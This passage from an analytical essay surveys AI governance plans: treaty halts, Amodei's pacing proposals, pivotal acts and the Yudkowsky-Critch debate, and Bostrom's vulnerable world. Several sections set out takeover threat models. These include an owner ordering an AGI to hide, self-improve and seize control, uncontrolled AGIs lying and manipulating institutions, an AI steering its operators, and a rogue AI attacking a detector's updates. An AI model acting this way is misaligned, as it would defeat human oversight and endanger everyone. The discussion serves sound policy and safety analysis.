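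MAIM needs no treaty, and it leaves states free to develop almost any AI that doesn't frighten their rivals. But it works only if a rival discovers the dangerous project in time and recognises it as dangerous. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear as governments came to understand the stakes. Such facilities would weaken a sabotage threat as much as they would weaken a treaty. Scher and colleagues also warn, citing Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, that AI capabilities which undermine deterrence could start wars by encouraging first strikes.

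Sabotage would also affect a second stage. A carefully prepared sovereign would need data centres, and a state that felt threatened could attack them just as it could attack those of a reckless project. Under MAIM, every state with enough cyber or missile capability has something like a veto on a launch. That might protect people from a rushed decision, but a state could also use the threat of attack to demand control over what the sovereign does.

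### The case against a long halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. They accept these drawbacks because they think that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify them and that the real chance is probably higher.

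The most obvious problem is that governments don't want to sign. The paper acknowledges that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025. It proposes building the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so that the text is ready if opinion changes. Starting with a smaller group would also be difficult. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. To last for decades, the halt has to cover the whole world. The paper argues that if both powers led, most states would join in exchange for security and access to AI infrastructure, and that sanctions could persuade some of the others.

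Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would wait until AI is closer to being dangerous. They argue that nobody can reliably tell when that is, and that waiting allows chips to spread and secret facilities to multiply. They also want to stop before anyone trains an AI that could do much of AI research. After that, limits on training would not be enough, because people could use the existing AI to find more efficient methods. Governments would also have to control how people run existing models.

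This last point became more pressing within a year. By September 2026, Amodei thought AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If he was right, an agreement signed now might already need the more invasive controls. It would then lose part of its appeal, which is that people can keep using the AI they have.

A halt may also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei's forecast is right, a 20-year halt would leave many people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe uses from the halt, and Aguirre argues that tools can deliver most of the benefits. These replies work for diseases that narrow systems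 can cure. If curing most diseases took a general system that could run whole research programmes by itself, the plans would delay those cures, and their supporters would have to defend the delay as necessary for survival.

Scher and colleagues think a short pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research and developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they see a dilemma. Early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones may be dangerous before anyone has solved it. Researchers would also have to know that the AI was trying to help, or find a way to get useful work out of it anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer because experts disagree widely about how difficult alignment is.

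Critics may also worry about giving governments the power to track chips and monitor scientists. The authors respond that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, a state could spend decades abusing powers it was given to prevent something that was not about to happen.

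The halt could also end suddenly, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. A government that left the agreement might be able to train a dangerous model before others could react. If the world instead scrapped its chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft takes the more permissive approach because it costs less and seems more politically realistic. It acknowledges that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to decide whether to trust the agreement or abandon it and build superintelligence themselves.

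### Slower instead of stopped

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that would have to stop signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, believe that AI research may soon become automated and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They also believe that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

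The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign, since they can support building the ability to slow down without agreeing on when to use it or how bad the risks are. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much the signatories' views differ. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a planned approach to panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

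Amodei asked for an actual slowdown two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
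2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He says pacing is meant to give companies time to align and safeguard their models, not to halt training or technical progress. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend the time on alignment.

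In November, Amodei (2026) added an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The government would also be able to block unsafe models, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

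Even if each model could design and train its successor instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only six generations a year, and a 90-day wait only four. This would prevent an intelligence explosion within days and give people some time to examine each generation. Four generations a year could still be very fast if each one were a large improvement. How much the wait protects people therefore depends on whether evaluators can find a serious flaw in that time, and on whether anyone then stops the next step.

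Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, leaving only benefits and safety in dispute. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still say no. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it couldn't.

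Other critics think that Amodei wants too much control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects that regulating the largest laboratories will let them write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei has a partial answer. He wants independent evaluators as well as regulators, opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and does not want compliance to protect companies from liability. None of these measures specifies what people should do if a regulator abuses its powers.

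The more immediate problem with Amodei's international step is that it asks China to cooperate while trying to preserve an American lead over it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War playbook. The draft treaty avoids this conflict by giving both powers an equal veto, which means giving up the American lead.

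### What the companies did themselves

By late 2026 Anthropic had put some of this into practice. It postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest part of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not finished. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

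The Italian site Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has introduced its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a new model, the company will not use it to improve the capabilities of future models, though it may use it for safety research. This wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to require. If training a successor took no time, the rule would allow 26 generations of models a year.

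Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had access similar to what Anthropic's employees have. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement, which OpenAI also promised to adopt, but says the companies are not giving evaluators everything that employee access implies, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also delayed the internal use of one advanced model and moved some staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that another 100 employees are due to move.

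These measures are far smaller than what the plans require. Anthropic's six-week delay is about 0.6 per cent of ControlAI's 20 years, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the one or two years that Amodei hopes to gain. The draft treaty would stop every large training run in the world, whereas Anthropic delayed one run of its own and could go on using and improving its existing models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to slow development but continued to release frontier models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

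A single company probably couldn't do much more without falling behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that an American pause would gain around six months. If these estimates are right, voluntary restraint can delay development by weeks or months, while the plans need years or decades. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also points to commercial pressure. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call in general terms, without endorsing the whole plan. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion. Anthropic's shares started trading in November, and investors now have an interest in how long any future delay lasts.

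### How each plan would end

A two-stage plan needs a condition for leaving the first stage, and the published plans differ most on this.

| Plan | What stops | What limited AI may still do | For how long | Who checks | Exit condition | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | AI that people do not control | Serve people as a tool | 20 years | New national and international institutions | A length of time, with no test in the outline of its phases | Transformative AI under human control |
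| Keep the Future Human | Systems that are autonomous, general and superhuman | Work as tools, with general ability up to about the human level | No fixed period | Governments and an international agency | Strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue | Optional |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Run existing models, small or approved new ones, and special exceptions | Potentially decades | A technical body and the intelligence services of the US and China | Several suggested conditions, open to negotiation | Superintelligence, once it is safe |
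| Superintelligence Strategy | Projects that threaten rival states | Almost anything else, including military work | While the threat of sabotage works | Each state's intelligence services | None among its three parts | Not part of the framework |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Everything it does now | Not applicable | Tools that do not exist yet | None | None |
| Amodei | Early use of new models to build successors, and models that fail safety thresholds | Almost everything else | 60 to 90 days per model | Embedded evaluators, auditors and government | A check on each model | No separate stage |

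Scher and colleagues give the fullest answer to when governments might lift the restrictions. They suggest doing so once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods for superintelligence worked. They also say that governments should have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and that a single, internationally monitored project should develop the superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

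These conditions could be hard to satisfy during a halt. Researchers would build their record on models below the ceiling, but experts would have to judge whether the same methods work on a system far above it. If systems above the ceiling fail in different ways, a long record below it would prove little. The suggested international project could study more capable systems step by step, but it would then have to start before anyone knew whether the methods worked on superintelligence. The plan does not specify whether the eventual superintelligence would be a sovereign or a limited system under human instruction.

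Aguirre's exit conditions are shorter. Humanity could go beyond the gates with strong safety guarantees and "after a meaningful global dialogue". The first condition is clear in principle, though someone would have to decide how strong the guarantees must be. The second is vaguer, because people can talk for years and still disagree. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, has two similar conditions, scientific consensus and public support.

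ControlAI sets a number of years, which is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether anyone has solved the problem. Researchers might be ready after eight years or still not ready after 20. The three parts of the Superintelligence Strategy contain no exit, and a state would have little reason to announce one while its rivals were ready to attack. The employees' letter has no exit because its signatories are asking only for the means to start.

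Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, which is the third version of deferral from section 1. Such a ban needs no test of readiness, but a later Congress could repeal it, and other countries would have to pass their own bans.

Amodei's proposal is the hardest to fit into two stages. He would let development continue, with checks on each model before its makers use it to build the next, so nobody would have to decide that the period of limited AI was over. Each new model could have a little more autonomy than the last and still pass its safety assessment, until one was effectively a sovereign. Evaluators might do their job properly at every step and never ask whether people wanted to build a sovereign.

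## Does securing the world take as much power as a sovereign would have?

Securing the world would require stopping every project that might build a hostile superintelligence, including those whose owners refuse to stop. An AI that can only design vaccines can't do this. An AI that can stop them all would give either itself or the people who direct it power over every government, company and research group in the field. A critic can therefore argue that a two-stage plan defers the sovereign in name only, because someone must be in a position to rule the world before anyone can postpone deciding who or what should.

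The dilemma is hardest for MIRI's 2017 plan, in which a single project uses a task AI. A treaty spreads the power among governments, which makes it less alarming but doesn't eliminate it.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, researchers mostly used the term for events that secure a good long-term outcome or drastically raise the chance of one. Arbital calls the definition "guarded" because people are tempted to stretch it. For example, a researcher who wants an AI safety grant to write about robotic cars and unemployed lorry drivers can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step may be true, but the paper would still be one tiny influence among thousands.

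| Arbital's verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Making the most enhanced people significantly smarter than any unenhanced person; a limited AI that uploads researchers and runs them at high speed; a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising |
| Borderline | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that gives everyone an IQ of at least 120 |
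| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics; making a billion dollars on the stock market |

The world government is the most surprising entry, because it resembles what a strict AI treaty would create. Arbital doesn't explain why it calls this entry borderline, but one plausible reason is that monitoring works only while the government lasts and its officials use the monitoring well.

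Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up. A black ace is a hostile superintelligence and a red ace is a good one. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and dealing the cards 1 per cent more slowly would not be pivotal either.

This is a problem for plans that only buy time. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter there accepted that a delay can count if a second plan turns the extra time into a good outcome. If the second plan takes six years, a six-year delay is enough. The delay could also be open-ended, lasting until people can align a sovereign. By this standard, ControlAI's 20-year halt is pivotal only if people can complete the second plan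 in 20 years.

Another commenter would drop the term because it encourages people to look for one heroic deed. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. The commenter argued that many modest changes could similarly add up to a safe path for AI, without any single, recognisably decisive event. A defender of the term replied that most large changes may well be gradual, but AGI is a new kind of event, and people shouldn't rely on the general pattern when an exception would kill them. The defender doubted that any smooth process leads to a good future without someone deliberately stepping in.

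### Why Yudkowsky thinks a weak system cannot do it

Yudkowsky made the best-known case that securing the world takes a dangerous AI in his essay *AGI Ruin*. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the main passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). According to Yudkowsky there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that an AI could do while it was too weak to be dangerous and that would still prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. His argument goes roughly like this:

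1. When one project can build an AGI that could destroy the world, others will soon be able to. Yudkowsky guessed that five more would get there within two years.
2. The leading project has to stop these others, who don't want to stop and are about as capable as it is.
3. If people could do this by ordinary means, they could do it now, without AGI.
4. They can't, so they need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves.
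5. Such an AI is too capable for weakness to make it safe. Its makers have to design it not to do harm, much as engineers have to design a reactor not to melt down.

His usual example of a big enough task is destroying all the world's GPUs. He doesn't recommend it, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power an actual plan would need. When someone proposes a way to align AI, he asks whether it would work on a system that could do this. He thinks many proposals fail this test, because the system either couldn't do anything so large or would no longer be easy to align.

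The third step is the easiest to question. Governments can already inspect data centres and restrict chip sales without AI. They don't agree that they should stop dangerous AI development, which is why they haven't, but they could come to agree without anyone building a smarter machine. Yudkowsky answered that joint restraint only postpones the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. But his objection applies to a halt with gaps, and MIRI itself later decided to seek a strict one.

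The argument's last step also doesn't show that the first stage needs an AI with a sovereign's full abilities. An AI could be powerful enough to kill everyone if it were misaligned and still be much less capable than a sovereign. For example, it might be able to find and disable every large AI project but not to run an economy. This difference helps its developers only a little, though, because they would still have to get the alignment of a potentially deadly system right the first time.

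### Capability, autonomy and authority

An AI can have "too much power" in three senses. *Capability* is what the AI can do, *autonomy* is how much it does without asking, and *authority* is having the final say over what it is for and when it stops. An aircraft's autopilot is highly capable and makes thousands of small adjustments by itself, but the airline decides where the aircraft goes. A sovereign would have all three kinds of power.

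A defender of task AI can accept that the system needs great capability and reply that it isn't a sovereign as long as people keep the authority. This is a fair description of the AI, but the operators then have the power that worried people in the first place.

A commenter on Critch's earlier essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, asked what a team should do the day after it destroyed the world's GPUs. In the commenter's view, every government would treat the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories unless someone stopped them. The team would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armed forces, and would then have to replace the existing governments or persuade them to cooperate. The commenter concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the team into an "AGI-powered world government".

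Another commenter agreed that destroying the chips would achieve little without a way to prevent new ones, but doubted that the team would need military power. For example, the team might use AI to persuade the public. The first commenter thought that persuasion powerful enough to work would be another way of ruling the world. This seems right if the AI can persuade almost anyone of almost anything, but less so if it only helps people understand a real danger.

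Human authority might also become a formality. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* imagined an organisation whose AGI does whatever its operators ask. The operators would naturally ask it what would be best to do, and it would talk them into drastic action if it thought this necessary, or out of it if it thought this unwise. The result would be close to what a sovereign would have chosen, so the commenter expected the organisation's original intentions to make very little difference.

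This depends on how people use the AI. Operators who ask only for a list of data centres get much less strategic advice than operators who ask what to do about the world. The behaviourist genie of section 1 understands little about human minds, so it would be bad at persuading people. But a team about to take the most important action in history would have strong reasons to want the best advice available, so a rule against asking for it might not last.

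Speed would weaken human control even if nobody asked for advice. If an operation against 10,000 sites required 20 decisions at each, one person checking a decision every minute without sleeping would need 139 days. A larger staff would help, but if the operation went only as fast as a committee could review it, rivals would have plenty of time to hide or retaliate. The operators would probably approve a general plan and a way to abort it, and leave the rest to the AI. They would keep authority over the goal but give up most of their control over how the AI achieves it.

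### Critch's case for sharing the work

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch argued that the plan would do damage long before anyone carried it out. An organisation that intends to shut down all its competitors by force needs staff who can tolerate an adversarial attitude towards the rest of the world. Outsiders won't want to work with it. As it grows, its members will start to suspect newcomers who express ordinary doubts. If the organisation ever gets the technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them.

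Competitors would also find out about the intention, for example when staff changed jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and would try harder to reach AGI first. Critch sees this as the main harm, because it intensifies the race whether or not anyone attempts the act.

Critch thinks somebody should be able to shut down the hardware of an AI that has escaped or that an irresponsible country is developing, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to plan this. Instead, a company could show its surprising new capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders, who would then help regulate AI. Critch accepts Yudkowsky's point that no weak AI can secure the world, and takes it as a reason to keep any single actor from trying.

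*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* calls the alternative a *pivotal process*, in which several states and companies would each make part of the change and together secure the world. Its simplified example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Some countries might design the devices while others install them. The change would be gradual, and no participant would look like a conqueror.

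Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about destroying GPUs to be frank about how scary such plans are. Critch had asked readers to set aside whether the immune system would work, so he hadn't claimed to have a finished plan. But Yudkowsky's questions apply to any version of the plan. Ten governments that shared a system for shutting down computers everywhere would still have authority over everyone.

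A participant who had spent a career on hardware and software systems suggested that engineers could isolate the system's central computers, have people review the alerts and make it very hard for an attacker to take over the whole network. The more basic problem was recognising a rogue AI at all. Another participant said that a detector that reacts quickly would shut down innocent people's computers, while one that reacts slowly would miss the real danger. A precise detector that is never updated would have to recognise AIs that nobody has built yet. If it is updated, an AI could attack the people and software that supply the updates.

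One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* doubted that governments would cooperate. The commenter noted that they hadn't banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even though everyone understands what a plague is and no huge industry depends on the work. The commenter thought that banning dangerous AI would be harder, and that a unilateral act would be far easier. Critch objected that this looked at the act in isolation from the intentions leading up to it. The commenter replied that aiming for a unilateral act still improved the odds of carrying out a pivotal act by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for other people's reactions to the intention.

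An example with invented numbers illustrates why they disagree. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if nobody plans a unilateral act. A project that plans one has a 5 per cent chance of securing the world, but frightens its rivals so much that humanity's chance falls to 45 per cent if the project fails. The overall chance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45, or about 48 per cent, so the plan slightly lowers humanity's chance of surviving. Now suppose that chance is 1 per cent without the plan. The plan raises it to at least 5 per cent, even if failure means certain death. People who are very pessimistic about the default outcome can therefore accept all of Critch's points about fear and racing and still want someone to try.

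One of Critch's critics in the later discussion also wanted to seriously consider both unilateral acts and shared processes, and to use a process if it turned out more likely to work. The critic argued that each additional step or participant gives a plan another way to fail, and that delays might handicap the most careful projects. This is a reasonable research policy, but it doesn't remove Critch's worry, because rivals can't easily tell whether a group is only studying a unilateral act or preparing one.

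### When many people have an obedient AGI

Sharing power more widely has its own danger. Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that disaster might follow even if people solve alignment. He expects the first aligned AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because the people in charge like power and prefer their own values, and because an obedient AGI may be easier to build. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owners won't have overwhelming power, so a pivotal act would be risky or bloody and they might put it off.

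More groups would get AGIs that can improve themselves. Any owner could order an AGI to hide, become much more capable and then take over. Herd thinks the first to do this would probably win, and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. There, each player does better by betraying the others, even though they would all be better off if everyone cooperated, and nobody can punish a betrayal in a later round.

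The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of AGI owners. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they have avoided nuclear war with each other so far. If each of nine AGI owners had a 1 per cent chance per year of attacking, the chance of an attack within ten years would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 100 owners, it would be 63 per cent in the first year. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and fear of retaliation may restrain nuclear states, but an AGI owner who expected to win wouldn't share that fear.

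A reader noticed a tension in Herd's argument. If the first attacker wins, the first attack is itself a pivotal act, because the victory wouldn't last unless the winner could stop others from building new AGIs. Pivotal acts therefore can't be all that difficult. Herd agreed that the same capabilities allow both a winning first attack and a pivotal act. He replied that an act can be difficult and bloody but still succeed, and that decent people would hesitate longer than ruthless ones, so the danger is that the worst owner acts first.

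In a footnote, Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion. Tyre thinks an early pivotal act becomes necessary if AI-driven conflict comes to depend on technologies that favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side and can be developed cheaply or secretly. Otherwise, the case for acting first is weaker. For instance, if attacks took years of visible preparation, other owners could respond together.

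In his series on brain-like AGI, Steve Byrnes lists the advantages that AGIs nobody controls would have over well-behaved ones. The uncontrolled AGIs can steal resources, lie to people, manipulate institutions and cause disasters such as wars or pandemics, and they don't have to get different groups of people to agree first. A well-behaved AGI could be just as intelligent and still lose, because its owners obey the law and wait for permission.

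*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) describes a related disadvantage, the "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders have to protect many weak points but an attacker needs only one. If defenders protect each of 1,000 independent weak points with 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37 per cent. Better defensive AI could change this, and the world might have less need of a pause if defenders gained a decisive advantage in the most important areas. But many of the weak points belong to hospitals, power companies and foreign governments, and somebody would need the authority to make them accept the repairs. Even a purely defensive first stage therefore needs some power over others.

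Herd eventually put his hope in the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI. They might see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium, offering other countries a share in the benefits. They would enforce the moratorium with their AGI, using as little force as possible, and then work out how to launch a sovereign before someone ruthless took control. This is a two-stage plan with a very short first stage, because Herd doesn't expect people to hold such power safely for long.

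### What it would take to stop everyone

Halts also have to deal with small groups. The most detailed account of what that could involve is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about dangerous technologies in general rather than mainly AI. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are grey because they take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, governments could have done very little to keep cities safe.

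Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, there is no reliable way to solve the worst problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that nobody should be confident it is false.

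Bostrom estimates that halving the number of destructive people might cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, since a single attacker might be enough. If the materials are everywhere, states would need *preventive policing*, watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

Bostrom's extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and an officer reviews anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost around $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The main obstacle may be political rather than financial, because very few people would accept such a device and whoever ran the system could easily abuse it.

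Policing within countries can't stop governments from attacking each other, so Bostrom also considers strong global governance. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes him as saying that general protection would require both. Herd's obedient AGIs show why, since a state that monitored all its own citizens could still be the first to attack.

Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance applies only if certain technologies turn up. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that critics often misread him as saying that the world needs it now. He says that his paper leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government, and that a final judgement would have to include them.

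Frontier AI is currently more like a real nuclear weapon than the imaginary one made of glass and batteries, because it needs large stocks of chips, which inspectors can watch while leaving everyone else alone. Bostrom calls restricting materials a great way to reduce some kinds of threat. It works only while the materials are scarce and a dangerous project needs a lot of them.

### How a limit on computation wears out

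A limit on computation weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, which is called *algorithmic progress*. If training became three times as efficient every year, after ten years it would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as efficient. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty of section 3, would then perform like one that would have taken about 6 × 10²⁸ operations at the start, roughly 15,000 times what DeepSeek-R1 used.

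Threefold is close to what researchers have measured. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range was wide, from five to 14 months. The differences become enormous over a decade:

| Computation needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁴ operations would match after ten years |
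|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | About 4 × 10²⁶ at the start |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | About 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | About 2 × 10³¹ |

These figures probably overstate the progress that would occur under a halt. The estimates come from years in which companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips, and many improvements only become clear in large experiments. If a halt ended most of those experiments and much of the funding, progress would slow. At 1.3 times per year, for example, the total gain after ten years would be about 14-fold, and a model trained at the ceiling would match one trained with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations when the halt began. That is still several times more than DeepSeek-R1 used. Some improvements may also help only very large models, so small ones might stop benefiting.

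Governments could lower the ceiling every year to compensate. If progress is threefold a year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations after ten years to stay equally strict. A single H100 chip, at the speed the draft treaty assumes, could perform that many operations in less than five hours. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, and dangerous AI would be much more like Bostrom's easily made bomb.

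They could instead keep the ceiling fixed and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The draft treaty does this for research that advances towards superintelligence. Enforcing such a restriction means watching people as well as hardware, because a good idea can fit on a sheet of paper and many useful ideas come from scientists with no interest in superintelligence. A strict halt therefore becomes more intrusive over time, either because the ceiling falls or because officials have to police more kinds of research. Slower progress postpones this, perhaps by decades, but only an almost complete stop would prevent it.

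### What power the first stage needs

| | One project acting alone | A treaty among the main powers | A sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the AI | Enough to overcome resistance from any state | Existing systems, or none, at first | As much as it can acquire |
| Autonomy of the AI | Limited in principle, but high during a fast operation | Low | Complete |
| Who has the final say | The project's leaders | Governments that can block one another | The AI |
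| Power over everyone else | Sudden and very broad | Narrow at first, probably growing | Complete |

A project that acts alone needs an AI almost as dangerous as a sovereign, because it has to defeat opponents who have armies and AIs of their own. The AI doesn't need open-ended goals or authority over its operators. But those few people would rule the world, with more power than any government in history, at least until they gave it up. The critic's charge is therefore mostly true of unilateral plans.

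A treaty needs little or no advanced AI, so it avoids the technical part of the dilemma. It does need authority to inspect facilities, control chips and punish countries that break the rules. Several governments would share this authority, which makes it harder for one of them to abuse but easier for one to obstruct. This is still much less power than a sovereign would have, since the governments only have to forbid one kind of project and can leave people to live as they like. But officials who can find every hidden data centre could use the same tools against journalists or political opponents, and the temptation grows as the limits become stricter.

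Herd's moratorium falls between these cases. Governments could start with a treaty and later use AGI to enforce it against small groups that have better algorithms. This would let them maintain the halt without watching everyone in person, but the enforcing AI would have to be as capable as the one in a unilateral plan. Its safety would depend on whether such a strong system could be relied on to do nothing beyond enforcement.

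## Can AI be kept within its tasks and still do the work the plan needs?

In a two-stage plan, people would want AI to enforce a moratorium, find hidden data centres, repair weak computer systems, help leaders make better decisions and work out how to align a sovereign. These jobs differ in how easily people can check the results and in how much the same skills would help someone build a sovereign.

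| Job in the first stage | Example | How people could check the result | Use to someone building a sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and monitoring | Searching electricity records for a hidden data centre | Send inspectors | Very little |
| Defence | Finding and repairing security holes in a power company's software | Test the repaired software | Some, because the same skill could help steal an AI model |
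| Better human judgement | Forecasting the effects of a treaty | Compare past forecasts with what happened | Indirect |
| Safety research | Designing training that stops a model from deceiving people | Run tests, where good ones exist | Direct |

It is hard to let an AI do safety research without also letting it do capabilities research. To make another model less deceptive, an AI has to read the literature, propose a change to the training, run the experiment and keep what works. Making a model more capable takes the same steps, with a different test at the end. An AI that couldn't help build its successors would probably be unable to help align them too, so developers would have to limit what people use the AI for rather than what it can do.

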